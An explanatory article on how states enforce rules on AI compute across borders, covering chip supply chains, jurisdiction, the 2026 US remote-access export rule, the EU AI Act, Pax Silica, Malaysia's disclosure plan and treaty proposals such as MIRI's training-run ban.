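# Multilateral enforcement of rules on AI compute

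## Why does enforcing rules on AI compute take more than one state?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Rules on AI compute limit that power or attach conditions to its use. For example, a state may require the owner of a large group of chips to register it, or forbid training runs above a certain size. One government can rarely enforce such rules alone, because the chips, the company that owns them and the developer that uses them are often in different countries, and each government has full authority only over the part in its own country.

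Engineers count compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. They measure a training run by its total FLOP, such as 10^25, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The usual reference for speed is the Nvidia H100, a processor built mainly for AI, which performs up to 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. A cluster with the combined speed of 2,000 H100s counts as 2,000 H100-equivalents, whatever chips it contains. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed in trillions of FLOP per second by bit length, so an H100 has a TPP of 989 times 16, or 15,824.

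### Chips as a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, mostly because it is physical. Anyone who downloads a published algorithm can easily copy it, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Unlike an algorithm, a chip is in one place at a time, and while one user occupies its computing power, nobody else can use it. Whoever holds the chip can shut a user out, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Chips also come in known types with measurable speeds, so counting them gives an upper limit on what their owner can train in a given time. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power.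 The paper estimates that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling.

Very few firms can make AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the logic wafers and joins them to memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. It estimates that four US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging by value in 2025. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, compares the chip supply chain, where some steps have one to three manufacturers, with nuclear trade, where each dual-use product on the suppliers'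 control list has between 6 and 59.

Not all AI chips have been traced to an owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known firms and unknown ones. The chips are even harder to locate. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, the one image classifier the paper relies on missed every site in its small sample.

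Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the technical side of international proposals and concludes that several of the tools they depend on, including on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of what a training run consisted of, are not yet good enough for governance. The case for using compute as a point of control is therefore strong for rules on making, shipping and installing chips, but much weaker for rules on the work the chips perform.

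### Owners, users and hosts

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other companies use some of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes of its own figures that an owner's nationality doesn't determine where the hardware is located, since US cloud companies often build data centres abroad.

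Suppose a developer in state A rents 2,000 H100-equivalents from a firm headquartered in state B. The chips are in a data centre in state C, and nobody has declared them. All three states have accepted a common rule that requires such clusters to be declared and restricts large training runs.

The case is plausible. In the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips but apparently could rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an article on the US rule of November 2026 that now restricts such rentals. The cluster is also small. OpenAI alone used nearly 900 times as much compute, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, at the end of 2025. Sastry and colleagues give roughly 10 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, so the whole cluster would need about 2.5 megawatts plus cooling, well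 below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

What counts as a breach here depends on the kind of rule:

- **Registration.** The owner must enter its chips in a register, and the breach is the missing entry.
- **Reporting.** The operator must hand over information about its equipment or customers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported.
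- **Approval above a threshold.** A training run above a set amount of compute may go ahead only with a licence.
- **Outright ban.** No one may carry out the run at all. Koopmanschap and Barten found four draft schemes with a ban of this sort, starting at anything from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

These rules need quite different enforcement. If the firm in B fails to register, it can file late, and a fine may be enough to make it do so. But a finished training run can't be undone, so an approval rule or a ban loses much of its value unless someone can intervene while the chips are still running, which requires action in state C.

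### What each state may do

International lawyers divide a state's authority, or jurisdiction, into three kinds: prescriptive (making rules), adjudicative (deciding disputes under them) and enforcement (securing compliance). Ryngaert (2014), in *Jurisdiction*, calls them interrelated and even sequential, because a state that makes a rule ordinarily expects to enforce it. Across borders, the sequence tends to stop before enforcement.

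States have a fair amount of room to make rules for conduct abroad if they have a sufficient connection to it. The encyclopedia entry *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga 2020) reviews the usual grounds. One is nationality, which lets A and B each regulate what their own companies do in C. Another is effects, which a fourth state might invoke if the model did substantial harm on its territory, though states disagree about how far this ground extends. Several states can thus have a lawful claim to regulate the same cluster, and their rules may conflict.

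Enforcement on another state's territory is much more restricted, and is unlawful without that state's consent. The leading authority is still the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice considered whether Turkey could try a French national over a collision at sea. The court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. Kamminga notes that the case was peculiar and was decided by the president's casting vote, but he regards this part of the ruling as uncontroversial.

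A state may exercise its powers on another state's territory if that state consents. The Netherlands agreed by treaty to let a Scottish court sit on Dutch territory and try two Libyans for the Lockerbie bombing. France had no such agreement with New Zealand when French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* there in 1985, and it later apologised and paid compensation.

In the hypothetical case, only C can send officials into the data centre, unless it invites someone else. A can prosecute the developer and seize its assets at home. B can order the cloud firm headquartered there to cut the customer off. Cloud operators control access through the network, so the firm could probably comply without any official from B entering C. But C may object to an order that takes effect on its territory, and it could pass a blocking statute, a law that forbids companies to comply with a foreign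 measure. The United Kingdom and the European Union both have one, adopted in response to US legislation.

With so few suppliers, the United States can on its own give developers who expect to need the next generation of chips a reason to follow the rules, by refusing to sell to anyone who breaks them. This is the best argument against the need for a multilateral scheme. But a refusal to sell affects only future purchases, so the 2,000 chips in C would keep running. It also depends on the governments of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where much of the supply chain lies, and they may not cooperate. In 1982 the United States tried to stop non-US firms from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, but suspended enforcement after strong protests from the states concerned. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expect similar resistance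 on compute from states that are building their own AI industries, including France and South Korea.

### From rule to payment

Any scheme meant to stop a breach has to complete six steps. Within a single country, one legal system covers all six, but for rules on AI compute, the steps are divided among actors in different countries.

| Step | What has to happen | In the hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
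| Rule | States settle what the duty is and who owes it | Does the firm in B have to declare the chips, or the developer in A? |
| Monitoring | Someone gathers evidence about chips and their use | B has the firm's sales records; C has the electricity data and the building |
| Finding | A recognised authority concludes that a breach occurred | The three governments may read the same evidence differently |
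| Authorisation | A decision permits a particular measure | C consents, or a joint body decides |
| Measure | Someone stops, reverses or penalises the breach | C cuts the power, B orders the firm to end the rental, A fines the developer |
| Payment | Someone bears the cost | Inspectors need salaries, and the firm may claim compensation if the finding was wrong |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for an international AI agency, shows why these steps should be kept separate. It inspects nuclear sites, and its board can refer a state it believes to be in breach to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, stresses that the agency has no authority to act beyond that. It monitors and contributes to a finding, but other bodies authorise and take measures. A proposal for "an IAEA for AI" therefore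 covers perhaps half of the steps, and those it leaves out involve most of the political difficulty. Technical work has a similar gap. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and say that they do not specify what response should follow.

### Shared and authorised enforcement

States can carry out the later steps in two ways. In shared enforcement, each state acts at home under common rules. C inspects the data centre, B deals with the firm and A deals with the developer, so none of them needs permission to act abroad. Nuclear export controls work like this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that individual states, not the IAEA, apply these controls and coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The paper predicts that a compute agency would depend on its members in the same way.

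In authorised enforcement, a joint decision permits someone to take a measure that would otherwise be unlawful or at least open to challenge. Economic sanctions are the familiar example. Kamminga observes that sanctions with effects abroad may be unproblematic when they carry out a Security Council decision, and controversial when one state imposes them alone. The decision can also come before a breach. A treaty in which C agrees to admit inspectors, or to let a joint body order a shutdown, is the kind of permission that the *Lotus* judgment requires, though it binds only the states that have joined.

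Which of the two is needed depends mainly on C. If C is willing and able to act, shared enforcement is simpler and probably faster. If C profits from the data centre, doubts the evidence, or has no inspectors who could judge it, A and B can still put pressure on their own companies, but nobody can lawfully enter the building without permission from C or an authority that C has accepted.

### The clock

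All of this takes time, and one can estimate how much is available before a training run ends. Chips average less than their peak speed because they wait for data from memory and from one another, and 40% of peak is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, the cluster in C performs 2,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 7.9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, 10^25 in about 146 days, and 10^26 in four years. The EU's AI Act treats a model as a systemic risk at 10^25. The assumed speed affects the length of the run less than the threshold does. A run to 10^24 takes 19 or 20 days at 30% of peak and about 12 days at 50%. Doubling the number of chips would halve all of these times.

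A decision that takes longer than the run comes too late to stop it. Late measures can still punish the developer, deter others or cut off future chips. But by then the authorities have to control a trained model instead of a building full of hardware, and a model is a file that people can copy, pass on and run on far fewer chips. The authorities also have less time than the full length of the run, because they can't start deliberating until evidence arrives. If they learn of the rental on day ten, they have five days to make a finding, authorise a shutdown and carry it out when the limit is 10^24 FLOP, and about 136 days when it is 10^25.

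## How are compute rules enforced across borders today?

No international body can currently order a company to stop using AI chips, so governments that want a rule to work abroad have so far relied on other means. The United States attaches conditions to its chips that apply wherever the chips go. EU countries have given the European Commission the power to supervise large AI models on their common market. Elsewhere, groups of states agree on shared aims and leave each government to act under its own law.

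### The US rule on remote access

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule on renting advanced chips. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), suppliers already needed a US licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to a company anywhere in the world with a Chinese headquarters or parent. But a Chinese company could rent computing time in a Malaysian data centre without importing any chips. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November.

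An earlier US scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have been broader. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, creating a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries and controls on exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS delayed the compliance date so that companies could study the rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long period of uncertainty after that announcement about which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule formally removes most of the scheme, including the tiers and the control on weights. BIS kept the worldwide scope of a provision under which chips made abroad with US technology remain subject to US export law.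 Without that provision, the United States would have much less control over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed states. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names China, Belarus, Iran and North Korea among the group's members. At 15,824 TPP per H100, the threshold equals about 758 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, those chips would take about 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP and 386 days for 10^25.

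This threshold is low. The Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice this amount without a licence under its exception for low-volume orders, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). However, BIS counts only the computing power that restricted companies receive, so a data centre with 50,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese customers and stay below the threshold.

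BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as one system. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by spreading 2,000 H100s over three connected buildings. It is less clear whether the rule covers a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of several unrelated companies. If the customer trained one model on all of them, the sites would have to exchange data constantly, so BIS could presumably treat them as linked. If it gave each site a separate job, the rule might not apply to any of them.

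The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. BIS treats a switch to renting above the trigger as an "in-country transfer", which needs authorisation even though the chips stay where they are. Whoever has the hardware must get that authorisation, including an operator that had no part in importing it. This is probably the most ambitious part of the rule. The rule also covers indirect use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the licence requirement extends to a data centre whose customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company.

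### Who has to check the customers

Suppliers do much of the monitoring. They must ask the foreign data centre about its own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't give enough information, and the supplier doesn't resolve the doubt, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. US export law already defined knowledge broadly, to include awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Even a supplier that needs no licence must warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one.

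Companies that only rank or recommend products and content, such as online shops, can get an exemption for that use if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or software.

The 2,000 H100s in the hypothetical state C have a combined TPP of about 31.6 million, well above the trigger. If the developer in A has a Chinese parent, the firm in B may need a US licence even though A, B and C are all outside the United States. If the developer is French and works only for itself, the worldwide rental rule doesn't apply, however large the training run. The rule restricts who may use US chips, so the United States would need a different trigger to enforce a common limit on training.

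### Five countries and a deadline

BIS also singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, the term for chips ending up with users who may not have them. Advanced chips sent to or within these countries now generally need a licence whoever the final customer is. The two requirements differ in several ways:

| | Rental to restricted companies | Shipments to the five countries |
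|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Any country | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil |
| Trigger | More than 12,000,000 TPP for restricted companies | Any shipment of the listed chips or servers |
| US-headquartered operators | No general exemption | Exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month |
| How BIS decides | Case by case | Case by case, with attention to the country's own controls |

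The last of these points gives the five governments a reason to cooperate. According to The National Law Review (2026), BIS will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement. The monthly reports must list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Over time, BIS could use them to build something close to a register of chips shipped to US-owned operators in the five countries.

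Head Topics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* reports that Singaporean operators need licences, while their American competitors Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't need them for the same destination. Singapore's government said it was talking to the US authorities about "trusted access" for its companies. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities.

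Data centres that already provided significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. In that time the 2,000 H100s in the example could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP but not one of 10^25. An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't say which existing prohibition the licence would lift and never defines "significant", although it seems to mean the 12,000,000 TPP trigger. The main penalty for ignoring the deadline therefore appears to be restricted access to later chips.

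Governments that tolerate evasion also face consequences, and BIS said it would watch for them. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions, new licence rules and additions to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need special permission to receive US goods. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds a downgrade of the country's export-control status and temporary export bans on the foreigners involved. The United States would decide alone whether a country had tolerated evasion. None of the accounts of the rule describes a joint finding or a neutral body that could hear that country's case.

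### Does BIS have the authority?

The rule rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the US government power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of sensitive goods. But renting out a chip sends no goods to the customer, and for that reason BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. WilmerHale adds that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's powers to cloud services, apparently because BIS thought it needed them. Congress hasn't passed the bill.

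US regulations already define an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. BIS can therefore argue that when a data centre starts to serve a Chinese company, the use of its chips changes and this counts as a transfer, even if nobody moves them. The argument is stronger for a data centre that gives most of its capacity to one customer than for one that rents out small shares by the hour, where it's hard to say which chips have a new user.

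It is less obvious how a court would come to decide the question. The 2018 Act exempts export rules from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its chapter on judicial review. A company might have to raise the point as a defence against a penalty, or claim that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. It would also have to challenge an agency it depends on for licences.

How the government issued the rule may add to the doubt. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce cited the 2018 Act as grounds for skipping the usual notice and comment before a rule takes effect. The rule is already in force, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text and directed its release. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement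 within the government. This doesn't by itself make the rule unlawful, but foreign governments may wonder how firmly BIS will apply a rule it didn't write.

BIS's reading of an older provision is also disputed. The provision requires a licence for exports "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS now maintains that this always covered a data centre in which such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of total compute, and it advises violators to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. Some companies seem to have planned around a similar threshold. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia had told cloud partners to cap Chinese customers at 49% of new business.

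### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a firmer legal basis for shared enforcement, because the member states have already accepted a common legislature, regulator and court. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks.

The EU AI Act uses training compute to identify which models get the strictest treatment. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power in advance, so they can often know before training ends. A developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic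 risk, but the Commission can reject that argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, or amend the threshold.

These rules don't limit how much compute a developer may use for training. A developer may cross the 10^25 reporting threshold, but failing to notify is a breach. Above the threshold, it must also test its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

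The Act divides enforcement between models and products. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, has exclusive power to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities supervise most products built with AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. If a national authority needs information about the underlying model to investigate a product, it can ask the AI Office for help. This arrangement prevents 27 separate investigations of the same model, so smaller states don't have to hire experts to conduct their own.

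The Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model, with access that may include the source code. It can have independent experts carry out the evaluation. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a risk. If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the EU market.

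Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its answer. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The duties began in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, so the system has had little time to build an enforcement record.

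Within the EU, one legal order covers every step from the rule to the penalty, but it relies on institutions that the member states built over decades for other purposes. Enforcement also depends on a link to the EU market. If the developer in A trains its model on the cluster in C and never offers it in Europe, the Commission has no obvious basis for acting. Even if the model is withdrawn from the market, the developer keeps a copy. The Commission would also rely heavily on the developer's own figure for training compute, since the electricity and rental records would be in C and B.

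### Wassenaar and Pax Silica

Most states have no common regulator of this kind and coordinate their national controls instead. The main forum for sensitive technology is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 participating states. They agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and each state then puts the lists into its own law. The arrangement is a political commitment, not a treaty. It has a small secretariat in Vienna but no inspectors, and it can't penalise a member that fails to apply a control.

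Members exchange information about licences. If one state refuses to export an item on the dual-use list, the others can still sell it, but a member that approves an essentially identical sale within three years of the refusal is expected to notify the rest. This puts modest pressure on members and works best among governments that care about one another's opinion.

The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so a single member can block a new control. Russia is a member, while Taiwan and China are not. These gaps in membership and the risk of a veto have encouraged states to work outside the arrangement. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, and waived licence requirements for many exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Consensus does help enforcement, because every member has accepted the list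 it's supposed to apply. But chip performance changes from year to year, so a list that any member can hold up is likely to fall behind.

Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, avoids the problem by choosing its participants. It began in December 2025 with a handful of countries. By mid-2026 it included 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* is a general statement about reliable supply chains and economic security.

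On 15 November 2026 ten participants went somewhat further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. VOA (2026) reports that they will work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could pose significant national security risks. The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, calls for cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each state with its own rules. The signatories also plan five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on security and resilience.

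The San Francisco declaration is not binding and provides no money, according to Key4biz's *Prende vita la “dichiarazione di San Francisco” sulla corsa all’AI*. Signing it doesn't exempt a country from US controls either. Singapore signed on 15 November, and BIS listed it as a higher-risk country in a rule released at almost the same time.

The Netherlands, home to ASML, was not among the first ten signatories of Pax Silica. A News cited a *Financial Times* report that the Netherlands would sign the following week, together with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission. Key4biz describes earlier reservations in Brussels about vague definitions and the EU's freedom to regulate. Bean notes criticism that Pax Silica is unfocused, too centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it well placed among similar groupings. China's foreign ministry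 objected to closed and exclusive groups.

A declaration of this sort could speed up the early steps for the cluster in C. Officials in B might pass on the sales records, and officials in C might check the building, because they already know their counterparts. But if C decided not to act, A and B could not accuse it of breaching a binding duty.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is a real example of C. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. It is also one of the five countries on the new US list. Since July 2025, Malaysia has had its own additional requirements for the export, transit and transshipment of powerful US-origin AI chips.

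Those requirements concern chips that move, while the planned disclosure of chip imports and power use would cover chips that stay in place. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 12 November, before the new US rule came out, that the government would put the disclosure requirement into law. According to a report from the national news agency Bernama, carried by The Vanguard USA, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects were operating, and Johari wanted to know which operators and large cloud companies were behind them. He was particularly concerned about tenants who had rented space, imported chips and later re-exported them.

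The plan has since narrowed. Johari told a Malaysian newspaper that only chips subject to US export controls would have to be declared (The Jakarta Post, *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says*, 2026). A register limited to those chips would help enforce the US rule but would be much less useful for anything else. It would miss chips that US controls don't cover, and if Washington relaxed its controls, Malaysia would presumably collect less information. Enforcing a common limit on training would require a register of all powerful chips, whoever makes them.

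The ministry also had no details yet about operators' Chinese customers. The Jakarta Post reported that Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because operators had never had to disclose this information and had mostly signed confidentiality agreements. Colocation operators, which provide the building, power and cooling for other companies' machines, may not know who ultimately uses those machines. This is also a problem for the US rule, which expects suppliers to learn about customers from the data centre.

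The technology site Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, argues that a mismatch between chip imports and power use might reveal something suspicious, but that power use alone can't show how many chips a site holds. Johari had not said whether operators must report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. Without serial numbers, an inspector who counted 2,000 chips couldn't tell whether they were the ones the operator had imported.

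The US licence deadline falls in mid-February 2027, and Malaysia's government expects to put the data centre bill before parliament that year. For at least the first months after the deadline, BIS will have to rely mostly on suppliers and on whatever information Malaysian officials can collect without the new law. Johari told operators to comply with the US rule, but on 24 November his ministry was still asking Washington for clarification and had not issued an official notice.

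### The Megaspeed case

A current investigation closely resembles the hypothetical case. Megaspeed International is a Singapore-based cloud company with data centres across South-east Asia and a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. It has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and US officials suspect it of helping Chinese companies gain access to them. Megaspeed said it took its US export control obligations "extremely seriously".

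There are two suspicions, and the law treats them differently. The first is that some of the chips went to China, which would have required a US licence long before November 2026. The second, described in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026), is that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to chips outside China. This was generally thought to be legal before 19 November, but it would have been illegal if BIS is right about its older rule. An investigator would therefore need to establish where the chips were, who used them, when, and for what share of each data centre's capacity.

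No single government has all of this evidence. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. According to Head Topics, its home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and FBI did little to help despite repeated requests. In Malaysia, Johari said on 12 November that the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. Less than two weeks later, he said the relevant agencies were checking the company and referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

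## What multilateral designs have been proposed?

Governments investigating a case like Megaspeed have no common institution to turn to, though researchers have proposed many. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies, from scientific panels to joint laboratories. Fewer proposals would enforce rules on compute. These differ in who belongs, what rule the members enforce, how the work is divided among bodies, and why a state would join and comply.

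### A ban led by the United States and China

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. The treaty aims to keep anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, at least until developers can do so safely.

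The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a government would have to report the training code, the data and the expected FLOP beforehand, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models, because developers have published many of them and nobody can recall the files. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps all of these figures.

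At 40% of peak speed, the 2,000 H100-equivalents in the hypothetical state C would pass 10^22 FLOP in about three and a half hours. Almost any training run that used the whole cluster would therefore need approval.

The proposal would also require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. The US rental rule of November 2026 starts at about 758 H100s, or 47 times as many. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all clusters above the 16-chip threshold, would update the register every 90 days, and would need permission to move chips.

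Scher and colleagues chose the limit so that a banned run on undeclared chips would be impractically slow. At 40% of peak, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But they would pass 10^22 in about 18 days, so the scheme would still depend on developers and governments honestly reporting runs just above the approval threshold.

The ban would start below the training compute of some existing models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by arguing that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit. The report cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match today's 10^24 FLOP models with 10^22 FLOP, which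 would need no approval. The draft therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms, though Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. This is probably the hardest part of the proposal to accept, but without it the compute limit would have to keep falling.

The United States and China would run the scheme as the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would approve challenge inspections, appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body and adopt the budget. Either country could block a decision. The Technical Body would keep the chip register and a list of permitted training methods, and could pause an approved training run if the model showed worrying capabilities. Both governments would also keep checking on each other independently, since the draft assumes they don't trust each other.

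States that stayed out would have no access to AI chips or the equipment to make them. Those that joined could use AI infrastructure for permitted purposes and might also receive security benefits. The coalition could impose sanctions on reluctant states. Taiwan is a special case because many governments don't recognise it as a state. The draft's solution is modelled on nuclear policy, where Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

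According to Scher and colleagues, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States alone stopped advancing AI. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. This is a good argument for starting with the two leading powers and then bringing in everyone else, but it gives other countries less reason to accept how the scheme is run. A third country would have to let US and Chinese inspectors decide what its data centres may train, and it would have no seat on the council above them, although the council could add members later.

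The United States and China are also far from agreeing to anything like this, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. In autumn 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks. But at the UN Security Council, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express.

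### How a ban would end

Two papers from 2026 start from MIRI's design. *The Closing Window* considers whether governments that aren't ready for such a ban could keep the ability to impose one later. In its version, each state applies the limits at home and lets the others verify that it does.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks at how members would relax the limits or leave. He assumes that the NATO states and China have signed, that a few less capable states have not, and that no member can switch off another's chips. The great powers would then face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

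Finke surveyed earlier agreements, including the NPT and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed term. Members would set up a new organisation at the start, and after the term ended, that organisation would specify when developers could safely go further. Members could then raise the compute limit in steps. A fixed term gives governments that doubt the need for a permanent ban a reason to join, but developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend the term preparing to scale up quickly afterwards.

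Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a case in which a non-member gets enough chips for a run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took around four months, so members would have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. The notice period gives less protection when the threat is a member, because a state that already has the data centres could start a large run on the day its notice expired, when a rival without spare capacity would only just have finished building.

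### Chips in exchange for safeguards

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes institutions that would permit and supervise large training runs. First, national regulators would require developers to give notice of frontier training runs, which he puts at around 10^26 FLOP, and might eventually require approval. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules and check whether companies and data centres follow them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology it supervises, for example by helping members gain access to AI for research.

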